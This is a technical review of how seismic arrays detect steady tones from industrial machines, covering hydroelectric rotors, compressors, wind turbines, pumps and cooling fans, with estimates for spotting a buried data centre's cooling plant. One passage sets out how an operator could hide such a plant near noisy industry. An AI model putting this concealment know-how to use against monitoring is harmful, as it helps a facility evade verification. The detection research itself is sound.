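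Steinwachs (1976), *Investigation of Seismic Noise in the Federal Republic of Germany*, describes a four-year survey with a mobile station, which usually recorded for at least 24 hours at each stop, well away from towns and factories. The line near 2 Hz seemed to exist all over the world, so in 1974 he raised the possibility that the whole Earth was being shaken by gravitational waves from a pulsar, a collapsed star that spins very regularly. The line actually wanders by a few thousandths of a hertz, but he could not have seen this because he analysed his data in 20-second pieces, which gave frequency bins 0.05 Hz wide.

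*Monochromatic Components of the Seismic Noise in the NORSAR Area* (Hjortenberg and Risbo, 1975) reports spectral lines near 2.08 and 2.78 Hz in recordings from NORSAR, a large seismic array in southern Norway. The frequencies of the lines varied, which ruled out a pulsar as the source. The 2.78 Hz line followed the frequency of the local power grid, and Hjortenberg and Risbo traced it to a hydroelectric plant. The 2.08 Hz line did not follow the local grid, so its source was probably much farther away.

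The hydroelectric plant was Hunderfossen, 4 to 14 km from the nearest seismometers. Berteussen (1975), in *Final Technical Report NORSAR Phase 3*, gives the matching rotation speed as 166⅔ revolutions per minute and the rotating mass in such plants as typically a few hundred tons. The vibration could come from a slight eccentricity in that mass. If a 300-tonne rotor met balance grade G6.3, its centre of mass could be 0.36 mm off the axis, and it would push on its bearings with about 33,000 N, some 40 times the combined force of the reference plant's four ventilation fans.

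Generators like these are synchronous machines, which, unlike induction motors, have no slip. The rotor therefore turns at exactly the mains frequency divided by the number of pole pairs, which is 2.78 Hz for eighteen pairs on a 50 Hz grid. When the grid frequency drifts, the line shifts with it, sometimes within seconds, and this smears the peak in a long record. The Norwegian team used a device built at the University of Copenhagen that divided the frequency of the mains voltage by 18 and fed the result into a data channel in place of one seismometer's signal. The analysts then knew which frequencies to look at in each stretch of record, and computing time fell almost tenfold.

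With this reference, the team could average for days. Berteussen (1976), in *Semiannual Technical Report NORSAR Phase 3*, covers five days of data in blocks of about 17 minutes. Between successive averages, the phase of the ground motion relative to the grid varied by only about 1.5 degrees at 4.7 km from the plant and by 4 degrees at 13.7 km. The team wanted this precision to look for tiny changes in wave speed, but the method would also help anyone looking for a weak tone. It works for any machine locked to a grid whose frequency the observer can record. In the reference plant, that mainly means the transformers, because the pumps and fans slip by an amount that depends on load, and variable-speed drives break the link with the grid.

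### An 11-hour gap in the German line

In the early 1970s the seismologists Plesinger and Wielandt had split the remaining line, near 2.08 Hz, into two very close peaks, one steady and one that wandered. The western and eastern European power grids were then separate, and their frequencies showed the same two patterns. So each peak had its source on a different grid, and the wandering one, from the eastern grid, must have travelled several hundred kilometres from the Czech border or beyond to their station in the Black Forest. They suggested that a large piston compressor produced the western peak.

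Holub (1998), in *Some Man-Made Sources of the Seismic Noise*, reports vibrations near 2 Hz from large piston compressors of this kind at a Czech mine, although parts of the paper give a period that corresponds to 5 Hz. The ground moved by up to a micrometre at a surface station 730 m away, and by up to 100 nanometres (nm) at an underground station about 3 km away. Along one line of sensors, the amplitude fell with distance r as r^−0.53, close to the r^−0.5 of a surface wave. Holub also found regular 2 Hz vibrations at two sites in Slovakia. He could not identify the source but suspected generators in a local power plant.

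Bokelmann and Baisch had better equipment than their predecessors, with a national network of broadband seismometers and GERESS, an array of 25 sensors about 4 km across in south-eastern Bavaria. The strongest line at GERESS was at 2.083 Hz, which is 50 Hz divided by 24. A synchronous machine with 24 pole pairs turns at this speed on a 50 Hz supply, as does one with eight pole pairs on the 16⅔ Hz German railway supply. Several other lines matched possible synchronous speeds, but many did not.

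At the stations that recorded the vibration, the ground moved by only 0.2 to 0.6 nm, a few times the radius of an atom, with a velocity of about 3 to 8 nm/s. Plesinger and Wielandt had measured 4 nm at a Czech station 60 km north of GERESS more than 20 years earlier, so if the source was the same, it had become much weaker. Stations with high background noise recorded no peak during the same periods, although two of them recorded one at a quieter time.

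On 22 April 1997 the line disappeared at GERESS for about 11 hours. At the same time, it vanished or weakened sharply at every station in the eastern part of the network that had shown it. Part of the gap fell in the daytime, when there is more noise, but at all but one station the extra noise was too weak to hide the line. Separate factories were unlikely to all switch off and on together, so Bokelmann and Baisch concluded that a single source dominated the whole region, though that source could still have been several machines in one plant. In the west the line continued, and at one station near Frankfurt it seemed slightly stronger, which suggests at least one other source there.

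The gap was lucky, because while both sources ran, their tones had the same nominal frequency and a map of amplitudes alone could not have separated them. An observer would not have this evidence if the operator never stopped the machine, and data centres run around the clock.

### Finding the direction of a steady tone

A wave reaches the sensors of an array one after another. With an earthquake, an analyst can compare arrival times. A steady tone has no beginning, so the analyst has to compare phases, the point in the cycle that each sensor has reached at a given moment. A 2.083 Hz wave travelling at 4 km/s has a wavelength of 1.9 km, so two sensors 480 m apart along its path differ by a quarter of a cycle.

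Bokelmann and Baisch used a method called MUSIC (multiple signal classification). It compares the signals at every pair of sensors and averages the results over an hour or more. The tone produces the same phase difference each time, while independent noise produces random ones that cancel. The method then separates the averaged comparisons into independent patterns of motion across the array and ranks them by power. A single steady wave produces one strong pattern, and the remaining weak ones contain only noise.

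Next, the computer tries many combinations of direction and speed. For each, it calculates the pattern of phases that a wave would produce and measures how much that pattern overlaps with the noise patterns. The pattern of a wave that is present should barely overlap with them. MUSIC plots one divided by the square of the overlap, so the true direction and speed appear as a sharp peak, even when the tone is much weaker than the noise in the raw record.

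Tones from machines on the same power grid may stay in step with each other. Averaging over time then does not separate them, and the peak can appear in the wrong place. Bokelmann and Baisch therefore also averaged over pairs of sensors whose spacing and orientation matched to within 100 m. In simulations, this made the result much less sensitive to tones that were in step.

At GERESS the tone came from a bearing of 348 ± 12 degrees, slightly west of north. Its apparent velocity, the speed at which it crossed the array, was 4 ± 0.7 km/s. Successive four-hour records gave consistent results until the gap, when no coherent wave remained. A temporary array at a deep drilling site elsewhere in Bavaria gave a rougher bearing, and the two bearings crossed near Czechia's northern border with Germany. Every station within 300 km of that area lost most or all of the signal during the shutdown, which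 is the evidence that the tone travelled at least that far. At 200 km, an uncertainty of 12 degrees either way covers a strip about 85 km wide, which is narrow enough to choose where to put more sensors but far too wide to pick out a factory.

A single station would have been little help in finding the direction of the source. At GERESS the ground moved in a different direction at each of the five instruments that could measure it, and the pattern at each was stable. Two instruments side by side agreed, so the rock under the stations caused the differences. At Hunderfossen, an instrument only 4.7 km from the source recorded mostly sideways motion, which Berteussen (1976), in *Final Report NORSAR Phase 3*, takes as evidence of S waves, which travelled at about 3.5 km/s.

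The German tone was probably a shear wave too. Bokelmann and Baisch compared it with a mining tremor in Poland and an earthquake in Italy, both more than 300 km from GERESS. The strongest waves from each arrived at around the time expected for a wave called Lg and crossed the array at about 4 km/s. Lg consists of shear waves that reflect between the surface and the bottom of the crust. Because the crust traps them, they spread mostly sideways and weaken more slowly than ordinary body waves. The tone's measured speed also rules out electrical pickup from the grid, which would have reached all 25 sensors almost simultaneously.

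Bokelmann and Baisch never identified the machine. More than 20 years later, Fuchs and Bokelmann (2021), in *Persistent monochromatic seismic signals across central Europe*, used the much denser AlpArray network and found spectral lines at 1.72, 2.08, 2.77 and 4.16 Hz. All were whole-number fractions of 50 Hz and followed the grid's fluctuations exactly. Fuchs and Bokelmann traced them to water turbines in river power plants in southern Germany and Austria, whose vibrations reached almost 100 km. A water turbine is therefore a likely source of the 1997 signal too. But the 1997 bearings crossed near Czechia's northern border, so the machine that stopped that April may not be one of those detected with AlpArray.

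### A tone from Irkutsk to the Gobi

A similar line turned up by accident in Siberia. In the summer of 1992, American and Russian researchers set up temporary seismometers along a 1,280 km profile from southern Siberia into Mongolia to study the Earth's mantle using distant earthquakes. That work used about 5% of the data. In *Characterization of a Continuous, Very Narrowband Seismic Signal near 2.08 Hz*, Liu and Gao (2001) examined the rest and found a line near 2.08 Hz at most of the stations. It was still visible near the northern edge of the Gobi desert, where it was about a thousandth as strong as at the two closest stations.

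Those two stations were 32 km apart, and over 45 days the line rose and fell together at both. For about eight days in August it dropped to a quarter of its usual amplitude. Most other stations showed similar changes, so Liu and Gao inferred a common source, much as Bokelmann and Baisch had done from their gap. The line also had a daily cycle, and it was strongest when its frequency was lowest. This fits a generator on a power grid, where the rotors carry more load and slow down very slightly as demand rises.

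With so many stations at different distances, Liu and Gao could measure how the tone faded. They averaged its amplitude at each station over 35 hours without significant earthquake arrivals, subtracted the noise at neighbouring frequencies and fitted

ln A = ln A₀ − n ln r − π f r / (vQ)

This is the logarithm of the standard formula for spreading and absorption. The distance r depends on the source's location, so the fit has five unknowns: the source's two coordinates, its strength A₀, the spreading exponent n and the product vQ. At a single frequency, v and Q appear only as a product, so the fit cannot determine them separately.

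Liu and Gao ran the fit separately for each direction of ground motion. The exponent was 0.69 for vertical motion, 0.55 for north-south and 0.49 for east-west. The average, near 0.6, is close to the 0.5 expected of a surface wave and well below the 1 expected of a body wave, so this tone too probably travelled as energy trapped in the crust. The values of vQ were between 1,650 and 1,820 km/s. Taking vQ as 1,700 km/s and v as 3.5 km/s, a typical speed for Lg, gives a Q of about 485, so the rock absorbs little of the wave's energy.

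With these values, absorption reduces a 2.08 Hz tone to 37% of its amplitude every 260 km. At 25 Hz, with the same vQ, that distance would be about 22 km. Between 100 and 300 km from the source, spreading alone would reduce the 2.08 Hz tone to 52% of its amplitude and absorption alone to 46%, so together they leave about a quarter.

The same values make Plesinger and Wielandt's piston compressor more believable. The Czech mine's compressors moved the ground by up to a micrometre at 730 m, which would shrink to roughly 9 nm at 300 km, more than ten times the German signal. The actual motion would be lower, because much of the motion close to a machine is in soft ground near the surface and dies out quickly. Still, a large compressor does not look too weak to be the source.

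The three fits place the Siberian source about 45 to 70 km north-east of Irkutsk, at points within about 25 km of one another. The city has a hydroelectric station whose rotors turn at 125 revolutions per minute, or 2.083 Hz. (Liu and Gao give them 12 pole pairs, but this speed on a 50 Hz grid requires 24.) The match in frequency is strong evidence that the power station is the source. The location alone would not have been enough to identify it, because the fit assumes that the rock is the same in every direction and nearly all the recording stations lay along a single line.

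A second hydroelectric station, near the northern end of the profile, had similar equipment and several times the output, but the amplitudes showed no significant 2.08 Hz tone from it. Liu and Gao suggest that its rotors were more symmetrical. The force from an unbalanced rotor does not depend on electrical output, so a well-balanced 300-tonne rotor can shake the ground less than a badly balanced 30-tonne one.

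This is only a plausible guess, because nobody measured rotor balance at either station. Rotors on one grid also turn at exactly the same rate, so the forces from many rotors in a station could partly cancel. The foundations may also have differed. Whatever the reason, the strength of a tone is a poor guide to the size of a plant, and a quiet record does not prove the absence of one.

### How much of this applies to cooling machinery

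A generator can produce a detectable tone from inside rock. The Hyatt power plant at Oroville Dam in California occupies a cavern the size of two football fields in solid bedrock, and its generators turn at 200 revolutions per minute. *Continuous Source Monitoring* (2010) reports that an hour of averaging typically gives a line of more than 20 dB at 3.333 Hz at a seismic station separated from the plant by about 1 km of granite. That is a short range, however, and these are again big generators.

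Most of a data centre's cooling machinery turns at 15 to 50 Hz, about ten times faster than the machines behind these lines, and absorption grows with frequency. Background noise falls as frequency rises, which partly compensates. In the GERESS spectrum, ground displacement from noise fell roughly as the fourth power of frequency, at least up to the few hertz that Bokelmann and Baisch plotted. At higher frequencies, traffic and other machines may well add enough noise to offset this fall.

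The large fans of a conventional cooling tower are an exception. They turn at about 2.2 Hz, so their waves would travel as well as the German tone, but they are much lighter than a turbine. A fan with a 1,500 kg rotor balanced to G6.3 exerts about 130 N. If the German source was a 300-tonne rotor of the same grade, it exerted about 25,000 N, or 190 times as much. Bokelmann and Baisch measured the German tone's amplitude from 15-minute records. Because the signal-to-noise ratio grows only with the square root of recording time, one tower fan at the same distance would need about a year of recording to stand out as clearly. The fan would also have to hold its speed almost perfectly all year, which a fan on an induction motor would not do. Detecting it within a day would require recording from much closer.

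## Industrial tones and background noise across the United States

The German and Siberian tones came from unusually strong machines. To find a weaker one, an analyst has to separate its signal from everything else that shakes the ground, including many ordinary machines. The United States has unusually good data on both industrial tones and background noise because the Transportable Array, a grid of about 400 seismometers, moved across the country from west to east between 2004 and 2015. It was the largest part of a research programme called USArray. *The Design and Implementation of EarthScope’s USArray Transportable Array*, by Busby, Woodward and colleagues, describes stations in buried vaults about 70 km apart. Each recorded for 18 to 24 months before crews moved the equipment to the eastern edge of the grid.

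### A search for machines at 1,732 stations

The array's purpose was to study earthquakes and the structure of the continent. Marcillo and MacCarthy (2020), in *Mapping seismic tonal noise in the contiguous United States*, used its records to look for signs of industry. They searched a year of data from each of 1,732 stations for "tonal noise", which they define as a fundamental frequency accompanied by several overtones, or harmonics.

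Marcillo (2018) outlines the search algorithm's three steps in *The presence of tonal noise in infrasound records*. The program first evens out the strength of the record over time, so that an earthquake or a passing truck does not dominate the spectrum. It then computes the power spectral density and picks out sharp peaks. Finally, it groups peaks that are whole-number multiples of the same frequency. Peaks at 0.9, 1.8, 2.7 and 3.6 Hz, for example, form one sequence with a fundamental of 0.9 Hz. This step guards against single peaks that arise by chance, but it probably also rejects real machines whose overtones are too weak to detect.

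Most noise studies would miss these lines because they smooth their spectra, as *The detection of wind-turbine noise in seismic records* (2018) points out. McNamara and Buland (2004), in *Ambient Noise Levels in the Continental United States*, averaged power over full octaves. Around 10 Hz, an octave is 7 Hz wide and contains about 5,800 of their frequency bins. A line 20 dB above the noise in one bin would raise the average by less than 0.1 dB.

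The 2018 wind-turbine study tested the algorithm on two stations in Texas. One had many wind turbines within 100 km, and its records contained persistent sequences with fundamentals between 0.7 and 1 Hz. The other station, about 250 km from the nearest turbines, had no persistent detections. At the first station, the monthly number of detections grew along with the state's wind power over several years.

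Marcillo and MacCarthy found about 1.5 million sequences nationwide, an average of 869 per station per year, or 2.4 a day. One wind farm can produce detections at several stations for months, so the total is not a count of machines. The busiest tenth of stations each had more than 2,100 detections in the year, and over 70% of those stations were in the Interior Plains, the Canadian Shield and the Appalachian Highlands. Computing power was not a major obstacle. Rented cloud computers processed 5.6 terabytes of compressed data in 80 hours, according to *New technique separates industrial noise from natural seismic signals*.

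About 22% of the detections had fundamentals in six narrow bands:

| Fundamental (Hz) | Detections | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90–0.95 | 104,000 | Three-bladed wind turbines at 18–19 turns per minute |
| 1.80–1.85 | 37,000 | Perhaps the same turbines, with the lowest line hidden by noise |
| 2.50–2.55 | 46,000 | Synchronous machines, 60 Hz ÷ 24 |
| 3.30–3.35 | 37,000 | Synchronous machines, 60 Hz ÷ 18 |
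| 5.00–5.05 | 62,000 | Synchronous machines, 60 Hz ÷ 12 |
| 5.45–5.50 | 45,000 | Synchronous machines, 60 Hz ÷ 11 |

Marcillo and MacCarthy attribute the regional patterns to wind and hydroelectric power, which depend on favourable winds and plentiful water. The arithmetic in the last column supports this explanation more strongly near 5 Hz, where only about one band in eight of this width would contain a whole-number fraction of 60 Hz by chance, than near 2.5 Hz, where about half would. The band around 3.33 Hz also matches the generators in the cavern at Oroville Dam.

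The Seismological Society of America's *Mapping Industrial “Hum” in the U.S.* (2019) describes a conference talk in which Marcillo named some of the sources. They included wind farms (which his team had first noticed in infrasound records), hydroelectric turbines such as those at the Hoover Dam, and the large pumps that move water in California and Washington State. He stressed that these machines were much bigger than a household air conditioner. An earlier summary of the project, *Detection and localization of low frequency industrial noise*, gives a range of several tens of kilometres for such signals and identifies persistent Rayleigh waves among them. A plant under 200 m of rock would excite these surface waves only weakly at most of its frequencies, so the survey's ranges do not directly apply to it.

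### The 20 Hz limit

The survey could not have detected most of a data centre's machinery, even with a station next door. The stations took 40 samples a second, according to the *USArray Data Overview* from IRIS, the consortium that ran the array. A digital record can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, here 20 Hz. The algorithm also needs overtones, so it could not detect a fundamental above 10 Hz, whose overtones would all be above 20 Hz.

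On a 60 Hz grid, the reference plant's main pumps produce lines at 29.6 and 178 Hz. Its coolant distribution pumps start at 40 Hz, its chillers at 59.5 Hz and its transformers at 120 Hz. All of these are above the limit. The ventilation fans' shaft rate of 19.8 Hz is just below it, but the filters in a digital recorder usually weaken signals that close to the limit. The dry-cooler fans' shaft rate of 15 Hz is well within the recorded range, but their first overtone, at 30 Hz, is above it. Only the cooling-tower fans of a conventional plant, with a shaft rate of 2.2 Hz and a blade tone at 13 Hz, could produce a full sequence, so a plant with dry coolers would leave no trace in the survey.

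Real cooling equipment produces similar frequencies. *Characterization of the Virgo Seismic Environment* lists ten important lines from chillers, pumps and computer fans. Only the fans' line, at 19.3 Hz, is below 20 Hz. Some of the American stations now sample faster than they did. EarthScope's *The Legacy of the USArray Transportable Array* describes 159 that stayed in the central and eastern states and now take 100 samples a second. At that rate they can record frequencies up to 50 Hz, which includes the shaft rate of the main pumps but not that of the chillers or the hum of the transformers.

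The spacing of the stations also favoured strong sources. In a square grid with 70 km sides, no point is more than about 50 km from a station, so the survey could hardly miss a wind farm detectable at that distance. A pump detectable at 5 km has only a 1.6% chance of being within range of a station. The country therefore has many more tone-producing machines than the survey could detect, and most of them are probably small.

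### How strong the background is

Most noise studies compare their measurements with the low-noise and high-noise models from Peterson's *Observations and modeling of seismic background noise* (1993). These two curves follow the bottom and top of a collection of spectra from stations around the world. At 1 Hz, they are at about −166 and −117 dB relative to 1 (m/s²)² per hertz, the unit for all the noise levels below. At 10 Hz, they are at −168 and −91.5 dB. The gap between them widens from about 50 dB to 77 dB because traffic and machinery add most of their noise at the higher frequencies.

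Both curves stop at 10 Hz, below nearly every line of the reference plant. *Establishing high-frequency noise baselines to 100 Hz* (Wolin and McNamara, 2020) extends them using millions of spectra from stations with high sampling rates, but the extended curves still end below the 120 Hz hum of an American transformer. Most of those stations were temporary, set up for purposes such as recording aftershocks, so the results partly reflect where seismologists chose to put them. Wolin and McNamara warn that the true lower limit up to 100 Hz will remain unknown until more permanent stations at quiet sites record at high rates.

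Only 0.1% of the spectra from the Global Seismographic Network are as quiet as the low-noise model, and McNamara and Buland found that the lowest levels typical of any American station were 10 to 15 dB higher. They also describe stations in the continental interior as mostly within 10 dB of the model, which is hard to reconcile with that figure, so 10 dB is best taken as the quiet end of their range. At frequencies above 1 Hz, stations on the east coast were up to 50 dB above the model.

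Some of the best recent measurements of background vibration deep underground come from the area where Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands meet, a candidate site for a gravitational-wave detector called the Einstein Telescope. D'Onofrio, Koley and colleagues (2026), in *First results from a borehole network for the seismic characterization*, analysed seven months of records from seismometers 250 to 320 m down. The table converts these levels into ground velocity at 10 Hz, on the assumption that the east-coast figure, which covers a range of frequencies, holds at 10 Hz.

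| Site or model | Level (dB) | Ground velocity in a 1 Hz band |
|---|---|---|
| Low-noise model | −168 | 0.06 nm/s |
| Quiet station in the US interior | −158 | 0.2 nm/s |
| Einstein Telescope boreholes, between trains | −150 | 0.5 nm/s |
| Surface above those boreholes | −130 to −120 | 5–16 nm/s |
| Noisiest US east-coast stations | −118 | 20 nm/s |
| High-noise model | −91.5 | 420 nm/s |

If the acceleration level stayed the same up to 30 Hz, the velocities at 30 Hz would be a third of those in the table. A constant level is a reasonable guess for a quiet site, but near industry the level could well rise. The geophone that Happer and colleagues describe has a noise of 3.2 nm/s, several times the ground motion at a good borehole site. A listener would need a more sensitive instrument to benefit from the quiet at such a site.

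Bormann and Wielandt compared the noise at two German stations about 70 km apart, one at an industrial site in Hamburg and the other on hard rock in a quiet spa village. They put the noise in Hamburg 20 to 40 dB higher at frequencies from about 0.5 to 30 Hz, which is 10 to 100 times the amplitude. Hamburg's noise between 1 and 10 Hz fell by only 2 to 10 dB at night.

Background noise depends on geology as well as population. *Seismic background noise levels across the continental United States* (Anthony, Ringler and Wilson, 2022) mapped the noise at 1,679 Transportable Array stations, at frequencies up to 5 Hz. At 5 Hz, most of the noise in the eastern states comes from human activity, and the sandy, waterlogged sediments of the south-eastern coastal plain and the lower Mississippi region can amplify it by more than 20 dB. The Intermountain West was the quietest area, where fewer people live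 and many of the stations stood on crystalline rock.

Soft ground amplifies a machine's tone as well as the noise, so a noisy sediment site is not always as bad for detection as its noise level alone would imply. Bormann and Wielandt note that the stronger signal sometimes fully makes up for the extra noise. But soft ground also absorbs more of the wave at the tens of hertz where most cooling machinery turns, so bedrock is usually the better choice for a shallow sensor.

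### Traffic, working hours and wind

Traffic can overwhelm a sensor at close range. A car on a dirt road 20 m from a station in Idaho raised the noise near 10 Hz by 30 to 35 dB. McNamara and Buland describe most man-made noise as surface waves that fade within several kilometres. Bormann and Wielandt repeat old rules that place a sensitive station 25 km from power plants and rock crushers, 15 km from railways, 6 km from highways and at least 1 km from smaller roads. On soft valley sediments, half to two thirds of these distances may be enough.

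At a surface vault in Binghamton, New York, noise above 1 Hz varied by 15 to 20 dB over the day and peaked during working hours. A data centre runs all night, so an analyst can use recordings from the quiet hours alone. Sensitivity improves only with the square root of recording time, so one hour with noise 15 to 20 dB lower is as useful as 30 to 100 noisy hours, even for a perfectly steady tone. Weekends are usually quieter too, though holiday traffic can raise the noise.

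The daily cycle is weaker underground. The variation was about 10 dB in a borehole in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and 5 to 8 dB between 2 and 15 Hz in the Einstein Telescope boreholes. In one of the Einstein Telescope boreholes, far more disturbances were detected early in the morning and late in the evening than during working hours. D'Onofrio and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the lower background noise at those hours, because the strength of the disturbances hardly changed with the time of day.

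Wind shakes trees, poles and buildings, which shake the ground at frequencies from about 0.5 Hz to somewhere between 15 and 60 Hz. The effect appears in surface records at wind speeds of around 3 m/s, a light breeze. At 5 m/s, wind can raise the noise near 1 Hz by 10 to 20 dB, and above 8 m/s its effect can reach several hundred metres down. *Low coherency of wind induced seismic noise* reports that wind was the dominant source over almost the whole spectrum outside the band from 0.1 to 1 Hz. A windy night on the American plains makes detection harder because the wind raises the background noise and also turns the wind turbines. River noise varies with the seasons. Spring meltwater raised the noise at the NORESS array in Norway by up to 15 dB between 0.5 and 15 Hz.

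The theory of averaging assumes random noise, but noise near people is often not random. In Bucharest, Groos and Ritter found that only 40% of the segments of their recordings had the bell-shaped distribution of amplitudes expected of random noise. Short bursts from traffic were the most common reason the other segments did not, and rotating machines were another. An analyst can discard the segments with bursts, but a machine that runs all day affects every segment.

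### What a borehole gains

Noise in boreholes is typically 10 to 30 dB lower than at the surface, and most of the reduction comes in the first 100 m. The reduction grows with frequency. At 300 m in the German borehole, noise amplitude was more than fiftyfold lower (about 35 dB) at 10 Hz, but only 20 dB lower at 1 Hz and 10 dB lower at 0.5 Hz. Withers and colleagues found that a sensor just 43 m down improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 10 to 20 dB between 10 and 20 Hz, and by 20 to 40 dB between 23 and 55 Hz, the range of the main pumps' shaft rate.

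One night in July 2026, the vibration from a passing train stood out above the noise at all four sensors in the Einstein Telescope boreholes. At two of the sites, it was too weak to detect at the surface, where the background was 20 to 30 dB higher. Placing sensors much deeper would add little benefit, because earlier work in the area found that most of the noise below about 250 m consists of body waves, which barely weaken with depth.

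A buried sensor also loses some signal. A body wave that reaches the surface reflects back down, and the two waves together can double the motion there. A quarter of a wavelength below the surface, a vertically arriving wave and its reflection cancel. For a 25 Hz P wave travelling at 5,000 m/s, that depth is 50 m. An earthquake's pulse contains many frequencies and is too brief to cancel completely, but a steady tone could almost vanish at that depth. Sensors at several depths in the same hole would avoid the problem.

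Bormann and Wielandt cite evidence that burying a sensor can reduce narrow spectral lines from industry less than it reduces the broad background. This makes it easier to detect a target pump, but it also preserves the lines from unrelated pumps.

### Quiet regions and innocent tones

Detection range is much shorter in a city than at a quiet rural site. Suppose a sensor at a quiet site can just detect a pump's 29.6 Hz line from 10 km away, through rock with a Q of 200 and a wave speed of 5,000 m/s. With ten times the noise amplitude, the range for a body wave falls to about 2.1 km, and covering the same area takes about 23 times as many sensors. With a hundred times the noise amplitude, as in the worst case in the Hamburg comparison, the range is about 250 m, so the sensor would have to be almost directly above the plant.

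An operator who wants to hide therefore has a reason to build near industry. A factory that runs day and night would hide a buried plant better than a railway, which is loud only when trains pass. At one Einstein Telescope borehole, about 60 m from an active line, a passing train can raise the noise by 30 to 50 dB between 3 and 15 Hz. But disturbances took up only 7.5% of the time, and between them this borehole was as quiet as the others.

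On quiet ground, a sensor can detect the target from farther away, but it also detects more innocent machines. The number of these machines grows with the square of the sensor's range. If a region had one comparable machine per 25 km², a sensor with a range of 5 km would pick up about three of them, and one with a range of 50 km about 300. At the average rate in Marcillo and MacCarthy's survey, a network of 400 stations would produce nearly 1,000 detections a day. Most would be repeats from sources that analysts could catalogue once and then ignore, but new wind farms and factories keep opening. The survey also covered only low frequencies and mostly large machines.

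Pumps are hard to tell apart by frequency. On a 60 Hz grid, every four-pole induction motor about the size of those on the reference plant's main pumps turns at between roughly 29.6 Hz at full load and 30 Hz at no load. If drifting speeds limit the analyst to 40-second segments of the record, that range contains only 16 frequency bins. A few dozen such motors close enough to detect, at waterworks, factories and farms, would fill it with overlapping lines. Transformer stations and power plants can add lines at both 30 Hz and 60 Hz.

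Background vibration can also fall close to the frequency of ventilation fans. In *Application of space-time spectral analysis for detection of seismic waves* (2021), an array near the Virgo detector recorded a continuous wave at 17.1 Hz, within 1 Hz of the reference plant's ventilation fans on a 50 Hz grid. It also recorded a 5.5 Hz wave that came and went with the working day, which the study attributes to a nearby industrial complex. *MAGIS-100 Environmental Characterization and Noise Analysis* (2022) attributes much of the higher-frequency vibration at the Illinois shaft planned for the MAGIS-100 experiment to air-handling units, air compressors and a lift.

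The source of a clear line can remain unknown even at a well-studied site. All four Einstein Telescope boreholes recorded a persistent line at about 3.125 Hz, strong at two and weaker at the others. This is one sixteenth of 50 Hz, which would fit a synchronous machine with 16 pole pairs. D'Onofrio and colleagues suggest nearby rotating machinery, pumps or ventilation equipment, but they had not established the source after seven months of recording.

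## Cooling-tower fans and pumps at an Oak Ridge reactor

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee have spent several years recording the vibration and sound of the High Flux Isotope Reactor, which supplies neutrons for experiments and makes isotopes. Unlike the Einstein Telescope team, who had a clear line but no machine to match it, they know the machines and have logs of when they ran. The reactor's nominal power is 85 MW, nearly all of which becomes heat, so its cooling system does much the same job as the one in the 100 MW reference plant. The US government's nuclear non-proliferation programme funded most of the work because it wants ways to check from outside whether a reactor is running as declared.

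### The site and its sensors

A primary water loop carries heat from the reactor core to a secondary loop, which releases it through a cooling tower. The tower has four fans on top and three pumps at its western side. In *Seismo-acoustic Characteristics of HFIR Cooling Tower Fans and Pumps*, Chai, Maceira and Marcillo (2021) label the fans A to D. Fans A and B run at either half or full speed, while C and D can run at any speed. The top speed is 162 revolutions per minute, or 2.7 Hz, not far from the 2.2 Hz assumed for conventional data-centre cooling towers.

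Most of the studies use a single permanent station called WACO, about 50 m from the tower. It has a geophone that measures motion in three directions and three infrasound sensors. Since November 2019, WACO has taken 500 samples a second, enough to record frequencies up to 250 Hz. In February 2021 the team added 24 temporary seismometers, the farthest about 120 m from the centre of the tower. Pavement and steep slopes limited where the team could place them, so 18 of the 24 were to the south.

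In *Monitoring a Nuclear Research Reactor with Traditional and Non-Traditional Vibration Measurements*, Parikh, Flynn and colleagues (2019) used a different sensor, optical fibre (DAS), to record several start-ups of the same reactor. They describe fibre as more sensitive to environmental conditions than ordinary sensors. The fibre also mixes sound and ground vibration in a way they did not yet understand, which makes it harder to tell how a signal reached the cable.

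### Lines from the fans

In December 2019 operators ran the fans one at a time at various speeds. For each fan and speed, Chai and colleagues averaged the power spectra of 10-second pieces of the record, then subtracted the average spectrum from just before or after the test. Above half speed, the fans showed clearly in both the sound and the ground motion. Faster fans produced more energy and usually more strong spectral lines. The fans were easier to distinguish in the sound, because the ground also carried vibrations that matched nothing in the logs. The team also compared each fan's sound with recordings from the start of three reactor cycles over the next two months. Each time the closest match was a single variable-speed fan at full speed, so the team could suggest which fan was doing most of the cooling.

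At 80% speed, fan C produced different lines in the sound and in the geophone recording. The team picked out eleven lines in the sound, nine of them multiples of 17 Hz, the blade-passing frequency of an eight-bladed fan at about that speed. The geophone recorded only three lines, at 23.6, 101.8 and 152.7 Hz. The upper two are also multiples of 17 Hz and were present in the sound, so they may have reached the geophone through the air. The 23.6 Hz line was not among those in the sound. It fits the motor, which turns about 11 times for each turn of the fan, and it probably travelled through the ground. The motor's shaft rate may therefore be more useful to look for than the blade tone when a machine is buried.

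Two fans ran together in a second test in June 2020. When Chai and colleagues subtracted one fan's spectrum from the spectrum of the pair, the remainder roughly matched the spectrum of the other fan alone. This supports the rule that the powers of separate machines add.

All 24 temporary seismometers detected the fans. Chai and colleagues looked closely at two of the seismometers, one 45 m north of the tower's centre and the other 104 m to the south-west. Each recorded the nearer pair of fans more strongly. The two stations usually shared some lines from a given fan at a given speed, but other lines were prominent at only one station. Interference between waves could cause this, as could differences in the soil under each sensor. A list of lines recorded at one station is therefore a poor template for recognising the same fan at another station, even one only 150 m away.

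### Pumps without clear lines

Each of the three secondary pumps ran alone for about 10 minutes. Every seismometer detected them, but mostly as a broad rise in the spectrum rather than a narrow line at the shaft rate. The rise covered 5 to 50 Hz at the station 104 m away and extended to 150 Hz at the station 45 m away. Maceira and Marcillo (2018), in *Seismo-Acoustic Signatures of Operational Events at Industrial Facilities*, attribute such broadband noise to vibrating structures and moving fluid.

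Absorption in soil could explain why the higher frequencies faded. If the soil has a Q of 20 and a wave speed of 500 m/s, an extra 59 m of travel leaves 57% of the amplitude at 30 Hz but only 16% at 100 Hz. The same distance in the hard rock around the reference plant would leave 98% at 100 Hz. High-frequency vibration from a plant in hard rock would therefore fade less over short distances than it did from the Oak Ridge pumps.

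A broadband signal is much harder to find at long range than a spectral line. Narrower frequency bins do not help, because they reduce the signal and the noise equally. An analyst can only look for a small rise in total power. In theory, an hour of recording between 5 and 50 Hz would reveal a rise of about 1% if the background were constant, but real backgrounds vary by many decibels between day and night. The Oak Ridge team could see the pumps because it knew when each one started and stopped.

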